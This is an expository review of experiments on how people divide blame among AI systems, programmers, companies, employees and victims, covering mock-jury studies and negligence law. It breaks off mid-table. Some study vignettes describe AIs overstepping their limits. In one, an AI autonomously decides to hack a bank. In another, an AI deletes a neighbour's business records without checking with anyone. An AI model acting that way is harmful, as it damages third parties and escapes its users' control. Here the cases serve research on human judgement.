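If a plain warning system can attract responsibility, an AI that seems to have a mind should attract more. In psychology, mind perception is the extent to which people credit something with agency (planning and self-control) and experience (feelings). Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested its effect on blame in three studies that drew on real incidents. In one of these incidents, in 2020, Stanford Medical Center included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in an early round of COVID-19 vaccinations, and its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms".

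In the first study, 180 people each read three stories, rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. For each extra point on that scale, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3 points lower. The programmer's and government's shares were not significantly related to the rating. This was a correlation, so people who already wanted to blame the AI may have credited it with more of a mind.

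In the other two studies, Joo varied the description of the AI. Some of the 163 people in the second study read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read about a nameless program that did the same thing. This time participants rated each party separately from 1 to 7. The AI's rating was 3.03 with the human details and 2.36 without them. The ratings of the human parties (the programmers, company and government) were also slightly higher with the human details, but not significantly.

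In the third study's scenario, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of the 101 participants read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Joo went back to asking participants to divide 100% of the blame, now among five parties.

| Party | Share with a plain AI | Share with "Tony" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% | +4.4 |
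| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% | −6.3 |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% | +2.8 |
| Team managing the AI | 31.0% | 30.1% | −0.9 |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% | −0.1 |

Only the changes for the AI and the company counted as statistically significant, and barely. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* uses one-tailed tests here, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Neither change would have passed the conventional 5% threshold under the more usual two-tailed test. The finding that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind is fairly solid, because it appeared in all three studies and under both ways of measuring blame. The evidence that the company benefits is much weaker. Even with Tony in the story, the company received more than twice the AI's share of the blame.

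Joo suggests that companies gain because their structures are complex and opaque, whereas a programmer can hardly claim that the AI acted independently. If so, this is worrying, because a company is usually better able to pay compensation than a programmer.

### Separate scales and fixed totals

Joo's results differ between studies partly because of arithmetic. If participants must divide 100%, any extra share for the AI has to come from someone else. In the story about Tony, the AI's share rose by 4.4 points, so the humans' combined share had to fall by 4.4, and the experiment could show only which humans lost those points. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* is even more constrained, because its measure is a single slider running from "You" to the AI.

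When people rate each party's blame on a separate scale, they can blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. Suppose readers of the lending story give the bank 80 out of 100 and the model 20, while other readers, who are told the model is "autonomous", give the bank 80 and the model 60. The bank's rating is the same in both groups, but its share of the total blame falls from 80% to 57%.

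Separate ratings are more informative for studying whether an applicant will complain, because the applicant needs to think that the bank did wrong but can also think the model is terrible. Shares of blame matter when people have to divide something limited, such as a sum of money.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) provides the clearest case of people blaming a machine more without blaming the humans responsible for it less. Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short accident stories, including one in which a metal rod impales a car worker's shoulder, and called the equipment either a "machine" or an "autonomous robot". Calling it an autonomous robot was enough to raise the blame it received by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the blame of a manager who was "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety, much like a formal duty-holder. The manager's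 blame changed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so the new name can't have excused the manager by much. In another of their experiments, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when it was more sophisticated, but blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much either way.

People sometimes blame one party less and another more even when the rating method doesn't require a trade-off. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) found that as drivers and soldiers became less involved in a harm, people blamed them less and blamed manufacturers and technology executives more. This held whether participants rated degrees of blame or divided a total. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people about driving, medicine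 and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. Brown's ratings also fell on a separate scale when the developer appeared.

These results are compatible if people excuse a human when the story gives them a reason to, such as a smaller part in the harm or another party who behaved badly. Dawtry and Callan changed only the machine's name, and Joo gave the AI a dog and a hobby, neither of which has much to do with what a manager or company did. The main exception is that participants blamed Brown less when Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into two components, although this added no new wrongdoer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, a bank would reduce its blame only a little by giving its lending model a friendly name, and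 rather more by pointing to a negligent software company.

### An AI therapist and a human one

Experiments can also test whether people blame an AI more than a person who does the same job. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) gave 298 people a story about a patient who self-harms a few hours after a session with a therapist. The therapist was either an AI or a human helpline worker, and behaved in a caring, scripted or cold way. Participants rated the therapist, the founder of the service (who developed the AI or trained the helpline worker) and the clinician who had recommended it.

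Qiao and colleagues found no difference between blame for the AI therapist and blame for the human therapist at any level of empathy, although they had expected people to blame the AI more. Overall blame across the therapist, the founder and the clinician was higher in the AI version. Since the two therapists were blamed about equally, most of the extra blame presumably went to the founder and the clinician. When a human therapist was cold, people blamed the therapist far more than the founder or the clinician, but when an AI was cold, blame did not differ significantly among the three.

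This is close to the reverse of displacement. A cold human therapist takes most of the blame, so the people behind the service get less of it than they do when the therapist is an AI. One participant wrote that the AI was a computer program and "cannot carry ANY culpability", a reason Nissenbaum might have approved of. Others did blame the AI, some because it should have recognised how serious the patient's crisis was.

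Meier and colleagues also found that people judged humans and machines similarly, blaming whichever party had broken a norm. This fits the Brown story reasonably well. When Brown asked only for money, the AI broke the law and got most of the blame. On this view, people may blame the AI in a scenario mainly because the author wrote a story in which it did wrong. This view also makes the lending case hard to predict, because readers could see either the model's unfair scores or the manager's skipped checks as the norm violation.

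### Stories with the facts filled in

The stories in these experiments present as fact things that people in a real dispute would argue about. Brown's story begins "Investigations confirmed", and in it the AI "took the initiative" and decided on hacking "autonomously". Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out each party's role so that participants would not doubt the facts, but this comes close to telling them whom to blame. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's algorithm, by contrast, the two sides dispute, among other things, whether the software or human reviewers made the decisions. Carro and Lagnado also used only variations of a single bank hacking, so some of their results may be peculiar to it. Dawtry and Callan's main result is safer to generalise because they used 24 settings.

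The participants came from online panels, mostly Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Carro and Lagnado recruited only in Britain and the United States, and more than two thirds of the participants in Longin and colleagues' main study had a university degree. Joo warns that online samples may be unusually comfortable with technology. Both Joo's study and Longin and colleagues' predate the release of ChatGPT. Joo's data are from January and February 2022, and Longin and colleagues submitted their paper that October. People who have since used chatbots every day might find an AI called Tony more or less believable as a culprit.

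The participants' answers had no consequences. Carro and Lagnado paid them 75 or 90 pence whatever they said, and someone who rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 did not then have to decide who would repay the bank's customers.

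## Scenario experiments in which people blame the human more

In other scenario experiments, people hold a human more responsible when an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, by Greg Nyilasy and colleagues, reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total, in a setting close to the invented lending case. A two-member team at a bank assesses loan applications, and the bank later finds that the team made a mistake. One member is a human employee, and the other is either a second human employee or "an Artificial Intelligence system". The story doesn't indicate which of them was at fault.

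Participants divided responsibility between the two members with a slider, where 50 meant equal shares. Some read that they were the employee, and others read about an employee called Employee 1 or Jo.

| Study and participants | Mistake | Employee | Employee's share with an AI teammate | Employee's share with a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | "You" | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
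| 2 (602) | Falsified client information | Employee 1 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Employee 1 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296) | Loans that clients could not repay | "You" | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 (same study) | Discriminatory lending | "You" | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The employee's share was larger with an AI teammate in all six comparisons. (The article's overview gives 14.2 points for the falsified information, but 13.2 fits its other figures.) It made no significant difference whether the mistake ruined clients or only gave another team some overtime.

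In the first study, participants who worked with an AI put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it. Participants who worked with a human colleague put even more on the colleague, which is the only reason the study counts as evidence that people blame the human more.

Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. When both team members were human, most people in the second study left the slider near the middle, since the story didn't distinguish between the two. In the story about falsified information, the ratings were about twice as spread out when the team included an AI. Some participants probably put most of the responsibility on the AI, but more put it on the employee.

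Nyilasy and colleagues tested two less flattering reasons why people might accept more responsibility when working with an AI. One was that they might feel replaceable and admit mistakes to prove their worth. But participants with an AI teammate did not feel significantly more devalued, and those who did feel devalued took less responsibility. The other was that people might accept blame to look good, but in the first study a short test of this tendency did not predict participants' answers.

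They conclude that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's habit of excusing themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants had not assessed any loans and lost nothing by accepting blame. They were judging themselves as characters in a story, so their answers are closer to attributed responsibility than to what a loan officer feels after wrongly refusing four hundred loans.

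The slider also left out the bank, the manager and the software company, so a participant who thought the AI had failed because its developer tested it badly could not record that. In three of the four studies, one of the questions was about who should take most of the punishment. Since nobody can punish a lending model in the ordinary sense, some people may have moved the slider towards the employee while believing that the AI caused the mistake. The first study measured only who was seen as more responsible and found the smallest effect, though that could easily be chance.

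The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses before collecting the data. This left more room to pick the analysis that gave the best result, but the concern is mild because the data and code are public and the effect kept reappearing.

### When the AI gives the orders

Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their story about Henry Brown. In the new versions, an AI tells Brown either to hack the bank or to "generate money quickly", and he does the hacking. Comparing these versions with the originals shows how much blame a man and an AI each receive for the same role.

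| Part in the story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed Brown more than the AI in every row and also rated him as more of a cause of the losses. For a hacker who chose the crime, causality ratings were 92.7 for Brown and 79.5 for the AI. So when people blamed the AI more than Brown in the original story, they still blamed it less than they would have blamed a man who did the same thing.

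The gap in blame is 40 points when the hacker is following orders and 20 when the hacker chose the crime. Carro and Lagnado think the gap is wider under orders because people see an AI as less able to refuse. This explanation is reasonable, since a person has very little excuse for robbing a bank on a chatbot's instructions, while an AI that follows its user's instructions is doing roughly what its makers intended.

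The stories are not exact mirror images, though. In the swapped versions the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously. The two figures in each row also come from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to read about a guilty man or a guilty AI, and the two groups differed in average age (about 38 and 45).

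### Advice from software and advice from colleagues

An AI that only gives advice can have a similar effect. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes research by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation were blamed more for bad outcomes than those who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also felt more responsible and were less willing to make the questionable decision.

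Both conditions involved an AI, and only one added a group of colleagues. The managers may have felt more responsible with the AI alone because they had fewer people to share the decision with. That would be ordinary diffusion of responsibility, with the AI not counted as one of the group.

The university describes a second set of experiments in *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. The managers took more responsibility when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources (HR) department did, but only when the decision broke an ethical norm. A manager can tell themselves that the HR specialists must have had good reasons, and they can be asked to defend their advice later.

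This bears on whether people displace responsibility onto a machine as readily as onto a boss. An HR department can accept responsibility, as Milgram's experimenter did, but an algorithm cannot, and the managers behaved as if that difference mattered. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, an experiment with 806 people, likewise found that participants saw human advisers in medicine and finance as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and that this affected which adviser they chose.

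People also blame the human more in some cases where an AI makes the first assessment and a person makes the final judgement. *When Humans Collaborate with AI* (2023) reports this from four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading. This is hardly surprising, since the person made the final decision, but in the lending case the loan officer may have had no power to override the score.

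The university's first article raises the question of whether managers will still feel responsible once AI advice is no longer new. If they feel responsible mainly because using an AI still seems a bit daring, the effect could disappear as they get used to it.

### Easier on oneself

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, seem to contradict these findings. They concluded from three preregistered experiments that people shift responsibility to an AI more for their own wrongdoing than for other people's.

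In the first, 391 people imagined that they, or someone called Alex, had set a Tesla to drive in its "Assertive" mode and that the car hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants judged themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0. They also rated the car's agency slightly higher when they imagined being the owner (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian used this agency rating as a stand-in for the AI's responsibility. One of its questions was how well the car could feel what was happening around it, which is only an indirect measure of whether people blame the car.

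The second experiment gives clearer evidence of excuse-making. Its 587 participants read that they, or someone called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger after consulting Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. In half of the stories, the person kept $8. Participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley when Delphi had called this split ethical (−11.6 against −20.8), but more harshly than Riley when Delphi had called it unethical (−18.2 against −12.9). Delphi's approval therefore made participants more lenient only toward themselves, and they judged Riley more harshly with it than without it.

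In the third experiment, participants judged a man or a woman who kept $8. Without an AI in the story, they judged people of their own gender and the other gender about equally. When Delphi had approved the choice, they were more lenient towards a person of their own gender. People seem willing to accept the AI as an excuse if they like the person using it.

These results fit the lending studies better than they seem to. Dong and Bocian compared judgements of oneself with judgements of others, and every condition in their first two experiments involved an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Their fourth study made both comparisons and found both patterns. Participants assigned the AI 44.4 points when they were the employee and 35.9 when the employee was Jo, a difference of 8.5 points in their own favour. With a human teammate, the difference was 9.8. People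 shifted blame to the AI about as much as to a human colleague, but the human employee was blamed more overall when the teammate was an AI.

### The human as crumple zone

If people assign extra responsibility to the nearest human, others may escape theirs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

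One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on this mistake. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but that the ones on this plane had not yet been replaced. The design of the controls also prevented each pilot from feeling what the other was doing.

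The pilots did make serious mistakes, and American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for a flight. Blaming a pilot is therefore often fair, but other people have duties too. Elish describes how certification can obscure those duties. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, when a handover fails, only the pilot can have failed, even though research shows that people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency.

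After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian. Volvo's built-in safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

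In the lending case, the bank could dismiss the loan officer and say that it had dealt with the problem. The applicants would see someone punished, and nobody would ask who had skipped the quarterly checks. The officer is also unlikely to be able to compensate four hundred people. Elish adds that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault, so a driver who feels guilty for missing a car's error may never make a claim against its manufacturer. Blaming the nearest human too much can therefore weaken redress and learning in much the same way as blaming the machine.

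It is unclear how often this happens. Elish chose cases to illustrate the idea, but includes one in which the press blamed the computer instead. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that the machine had failed, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

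The scenario experiments support part of this account. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him heavily but still blamed the careless developer. However, they had read exactly what the developer had done, whereas in Elish's cases the public heard about the operator first and about the others much later, if at all.

### What the experiments compared

"People blame the human more" can mean that they blame the human more than the AI in the same story, more than they would if the human's teammate were also human, or more than an AI that did the same thing. Some of the conflict between studies comes from treating these as one claim. The table also includes Longin and colleagues' study of a car's warning assistant.

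| Experiment | Viewpoint | Who chose the means | Role of the AI | Comparison party | Scale or rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Self and observer | Left unclear | Teammate | Human teammate | One slider between two parties | Human's share is larger beside an AI |
| Carro and Lagnado, original story | Observer | AI | Tool that acts for a user | Human in the same story | Separate, 0 to 100 | More blame for the AI |
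| Carro and Lagnado, roles swapped | Observer | Human | Source of the request | AI in the same role | Separate, 0 to 100 | More blame for the human |
| Poznań, marketing | Self and observer | Manager, on advice | Adviser | Human team using AI | Manager's blame and felt responsibility | Manager is more responsible with direct AI advice |
| Poznań, recruitment | Self | Manager, on advice | Adviser | HR department | Manager's own responsibility | Manager takes more responsibility with an algorithm |
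| Dong and Bocian, first two experiments | Self and observer | Human sets the mode or splits the money | Self-driving car or adviser | Another person | Judgement of the person, −50 to 50 | Often easier on oneself |
| Longin and colleagues | Observer | Driver | Tool | Assistant switched off | Separate, −100 to +100 | Driver's blame falls but stays above the AI's |

Researchers have isolated two of these differences. Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime in otherwise similar stories, and this was enough to reverse which party got more blame. The fourth lending study varied the viewpoint. People gave themselves less responsibility than they gave Jo, but having an AI teammate raised the human's share from both viewpoints. Viewpoint therefore can't explain why some researchers find that people blame the AI and others find that they blame the human.

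None of these experiments isolated the effect of calling an AI a teammate instead of a tool. Nyilasy and colleagues think the team setting makes people look for the member with real discretion. But managers who merely took an algorithm's advice also felt more responsible, so the word "team" does not seem necessary.

The effect of the rating scale is also untested in the lending studies. McManus and colleagues found the same pattern with both kinds of scale, but on a different question, and no study in the table repeated the lending studies with separate ratings or let participants blame the bank. With separate ratings, people might blame the AI less than a human colleague but blame the employee equally in both cases. On the slider, that would show up as more responsibility for the employee.

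The stories also differ in how much they reveal. Brown's readers knew that the AI had chosen to rob a bank, while those who read about the lending team knew only that someone had made a mistake. Perhaps people blame an AI when they can see that it did something wrong, and otherwise assume that the human was in charge. If so, readers would blame the model if a newspaper reported that it marked down people who had moved house, but would blame the officer if an audit found fault with "the lending team". An experiment could test this by telling only some participants who made the mistake.

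### Autonomy or a mind

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results by perceived autonomy, meaning how free people think someone is to choose their own actions. An AI works within instructions and guardrails, so people see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, they asked participants which team member had more freedom to plan and decide. On a slider with 50 as the midpoint, the employee scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another employee. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

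The fourth study tested mind perception in the same way. Participants credited the AI with less of a mind than a human teammate, but perceived mind did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility. In Joo's first study, the AI's share of the blame rose by 3.8 points for each extra point of perceived mind. If that held for the lending team, the employee's share should have fallen by a similar amount, but it rose by about 1 point (95% confidence interval roughly −0.4 to 2.5). That interval excludes a fall of that size, so the two results disagree. However, half of the participants in the lending study were rating a human colleague's mind, which may affect blame differently.

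The comparison between autonomy and mind was also not quite fair. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility and on the same kind of slider, but they rated the teammate's mind on an ordinary seven-point scale. People who have just moved one slider towards the employee may well do the same with the next, which would make autonomy look more important than it is. No study measured both autonomy and mind in the same participants.

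The two ideas also overlap. Planning is part of what psychologists mean by a mind, and Joo's AI, called Tony, could "make intentional decisions", which sounds a lot like autonomy. Perceived mind may even be a result of blame. Dong and Bocian's participants credited the same Tesla with more agency when they themselves were responsible for the crash than when Alex was. Nothing else had changed, so they may have been looking for an excuse.

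Describing an AI with human details does seem to make people blame it somewhat more, since Joo assigned the descriptions at random. That does not make mind perception the main cause of blame, and the two are also only weakly correlated among mock jurors. Autonomy probably better explains why people assign more responsibility to a human beside an AI, but the evidence is mixed. In Carro and Lagnado's study, people blamed the AI no more when it chose its own goal as well as the crime.

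## What mock jurors do with blame the AI cannot bear

Participants in online experiments can blame an AI for an accident, but jurors in an American negligence trial can't, because the AI isn't on the form where they divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for an accident, first with the AI on the list and then without it. This let them measure blame leakage, the shift of blame from the AI to the victim or the user.

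Each participant judged two of four cases, and in each the victim lost $100,000. In the first, a fan made fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer used one to extort money from her husband. In the second, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital. In the third, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers. In the last, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted the business records of a neighbour who shared the server. The victim always sued the user and the company that had developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

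Before they started, participants learned a simplified version of the legal test for fault. A party is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Then came three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and they divided 100% among the other three.
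3. The researchers taught them legal rules that turn fault into money. Participants divided the fault again while a calculator showed how much the victim could recover.

The facts and the AI's legal status stayed the same throughout, and only participants' knowledge of the law changed. Participants could also see their earlier answers, so forgetting those answers does not explain why they changed them.

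### Who blamed the AI

In the first phase, 69 of 190 participants (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 individual judgements of a case (25%). An AI that hacked a bank in Carro and Lagnado's experiments received much more blame, but it had chosen to commit a crime. The jurors in this study were judging accidents, had just learned a legal test, and could give the AI fault only by giving someone else less.

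Jurors blamed the AI in about 40% of records on the leaked novel and 37% on the deleted files, but in only 16% on the fake kidnapping and 10% on the diet. This pattern is fairly sensible, because the diet plan was safe and came with a warning to see a doctor, and nobody could establish whether the scammer had used the AI's recording or one that the fan made with ordinary software.

Jurors who blamed the AI meant different things by it. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted files because it had not checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave it 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, and so seems to regard the AI's fault as partly the company's.

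How much participants blamed the AI had little to do with how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they use in daily life. They rated the agency and experience of those systems at the end of the study. The correlation with the fault they gave the AI was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Both confidence intervals include zero and exclude correlations above 0.3. Because participants rated everyday chatbots, not the AI in the story, this result does not contradict Joo's finding that people blame an AI more when the story gives it human details.

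### Two ways to measure a leak

In the first phase, three jurors each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once they could no longer assign fault to the AI, they divided it in three different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
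| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Absolute leakage starts from the idea that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault. Write V₁, D₁ and U₁ for the first-phase shares of the victim, deployer and user, V₂, D₂ and U₂ for their second-phase shares, and *a* for the AI's share. Then:

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

The two versions are equal because the shares add up to 100 in both phases. Juror A moved all 15 points to the deployer, so none went to anyone else. Juror B moved only 7 to the deployer and the other 8 to the victim and the user.

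Proportional leakage starts from the idea that the remaining parties should keep their shares relative to one another. Each first-phase share is multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*), which here turns 10, 40 and 35 into about 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. If V\*, D\* and U\* are these rescaled shares, then:

proportional leakage = (V₂ − V\*) + (U₂ − U\*) = D\* − D₂

Juror B's answer matches the rescaled shares almost exactly, so by this measure no blame leaked. Juror A's figure is negative because the deployer received more than its rescaled share.

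Blame leaked by either measure in Juror C's answer, but "leakage" poorly describes part of the change. The victim and user gained 25 points, and the AI had only 15 to lose. The other 10 came from the deployer, whose share fell from 40 to 30. Juror C must have changed their mind about the deployer as well as reassigning the AI's fault.

### What the victim loses

Most American states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by their share of the fault. On a claim of $100,000, the novelist could recover $90,000 under Juror A's answer, $88,000 under Juror B's and $75,000 under Juror C's.

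That assumes both defendants can pay. If the editor has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the author gets $55,000 under Juror A's answer, $47,000 under Juror B's and $30,000 under Juror C's. Each point of absolute leakage then costs the victim $1,000, whether the blame moves to the victim or the user.

In the invented lending case, leakage to the user would probably do less damage. The loan officer works for the bank, and American law generally makes employers pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work. The applicant would lose money mainly if jurors moved the model's fault to the applicant, perhaps for not explaining the house moves. Leakage to the user is more serious for the victim when the user is a private individual, like the restaurant owner. (It can also be unfair to the user, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.)

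Under state law, a small change in a victim's share of the blame can cost them a lot of money. Four states and the District of Columbia still use contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, according to a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer (2018, last updated June 2026). The author would get nothing there under any of the three jurors' answers. Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws* counts more than 30 states with a modified form of comparative negligence, in which victims get nothing once their share of the fault reaches a limit of about half.

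### Why the baseline matters

Nguyen and colleagues counted a leak when the victim's or user's share of the blame rose above the baseline by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

| | Absolute | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Records that gave the AI some fault | 97 | 95 |
| Leak to the victim only | 23 | 10 |
| Leak to the user only | 31 | 13 |
| Leak to both | 17 | 3 |
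| Total with a leak | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The proportional count omits two records in which the AI received all of the fault, because there was nothing left to rescale. The gap between 73% and 27% is therefore almost entirely due to the choice of baseline. Both figures describe the same jurors, so someone could quote the first to alarm legislators or the second to reassure them.

The absolute baseline rests on the moral view that the AI's fault belongs to the deployer. This view is defensible. An employer cannot escape liability by saying that an employee acted independently, and a company that deploys an AI agent to do the same job arguably shouldn't either. Nguyen and colleagues present this argument without endorsing it. But they wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, and their percentages imply that 25 of the 97 records come from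 those two stories. A juror who first gave the AI 10% of the blame for the kidnapping and then moved it to the fan who posted the recordings would count as leaking blame, although the juror may have been correcting a mistake.

The proportional baseline looks more neutral, and courts use similar arithmetic when a defendant is bankrupt. In a 1983 California case, the court removed an insolvent party and rescaled the remaining shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. But the AI differs from a bankrupt stranger because another defendant built and sold it. Rescaling can also hurt victims badly. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim and 15% to the AI. Removing the AI raises the victim's share to 53%. In a state that bars recovery by victims who are at least half at fault, this victim would receive nothing instead of $55,000 on a $100,000 loss, and the proportional measure would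 record no leakage.

Which baseline is fairer to a juror seems to depend on what the juror meant by blaming the AI. If the juror meant that the deployer was at fault, as the one who mentioned the deployer's settings implied, the AI's share of the fault should go to the deployer. One participant in the diet case did this, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." If the juror saw the AI as acting independently, its share has no obvious place to go, and rescaling is at least a simple solution. Nguyen and colleagues have some jurors' explanations, but they apply each baseline to every record.

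A more basic problem is that the second phase had no control group. Every participant learned that the AI could not be at fault and also got a second chance to think about the case. Juror C's change of mind about the deployer suggests that reconsidering the case played some part. The 292 records in which the AI received no blame could serve as a rough check, since they had no AI share to reassign. A better test would randomly assign some jurors to a form that never lists the AI. This would also be closer to a real trial, where jurors who privately blame the AI can't record that on the form.

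The sample is also small. Ninety-seven records from 74 people can show that leakage happens, but the true rate by the proportional measure could easily be 20% or 35%. Proportional leakage occurred in about 7% of all 389 records and reached the victim in only 13, about 3%. It would be a mistake to conclude that most juries will make victims pay for what an AI did, though the amounts can be large for the victims who do pay.

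### Jurors who can see the money

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings of fault to get the result they wanted. A randomly assigned third of participants learned only rules under which compensation changes gradually. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold. Some of these rules deny the victim any compensation, either for any fault at all or once the victim's fault reaches 50%. Others let the victim collect the full amount owed from a deployer whose fault passes 1% or 51%. Under a threshold rule, a juror who sympathised with the victim could change the award completely by shifting a few percentage points of fault.

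Jurors rarely crossed the threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 records when they had learned about it and in 3 of 131 when they had not. None of the four rules had a significant effect on its own. When the four were combined, learning the rule made a result that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for a proposal to let victims collect everything they are owed from any negligent deployer or user.

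None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the rule or the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's fault for the leaked novel from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified it by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story never said. Another cut the victim's fault for the deleted files from 50% to 49%, which raised the award from nothing to $51,000, and repeated the same reasons. These jurors very likely noticed the calculator, but they may have persuaded themselves that they were reconsidering the facts.

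Real juries may bend their findings more. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analysed nearly a thousand negligence suits and found that juries were substantially less likely to put a victim above 50% in places where doing so eliminates the award. Those places may differ in other ways, so the rule may not be the whole cause. The experiment does not rule out a similar effect. For the rule that bars victims at 50%, its estimate ranges from 3 points in the opposite direction to 12.5 points in the expected direction. For the rule that bars victims at any fault, only 23% of records gave the victim a share between 1% and 20%, the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to bend their findings.

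The mock jurors also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and then argue among themselves. A deployer's lawyer would have good reason to emphasise the victim's carelessness, and the victim's lawyer would reply that the company built the system. Deliberation might remove or spread odd answers like Juror C's. All of Nguyen and colleagues' participants also had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike most American juries.

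### Doctors who agree or disagree with an AI

In mock-jury research on medicine, the AI is usually an adviser and the doctor is the one on trial. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. These are the percentages of participants who sided with the patient:

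| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
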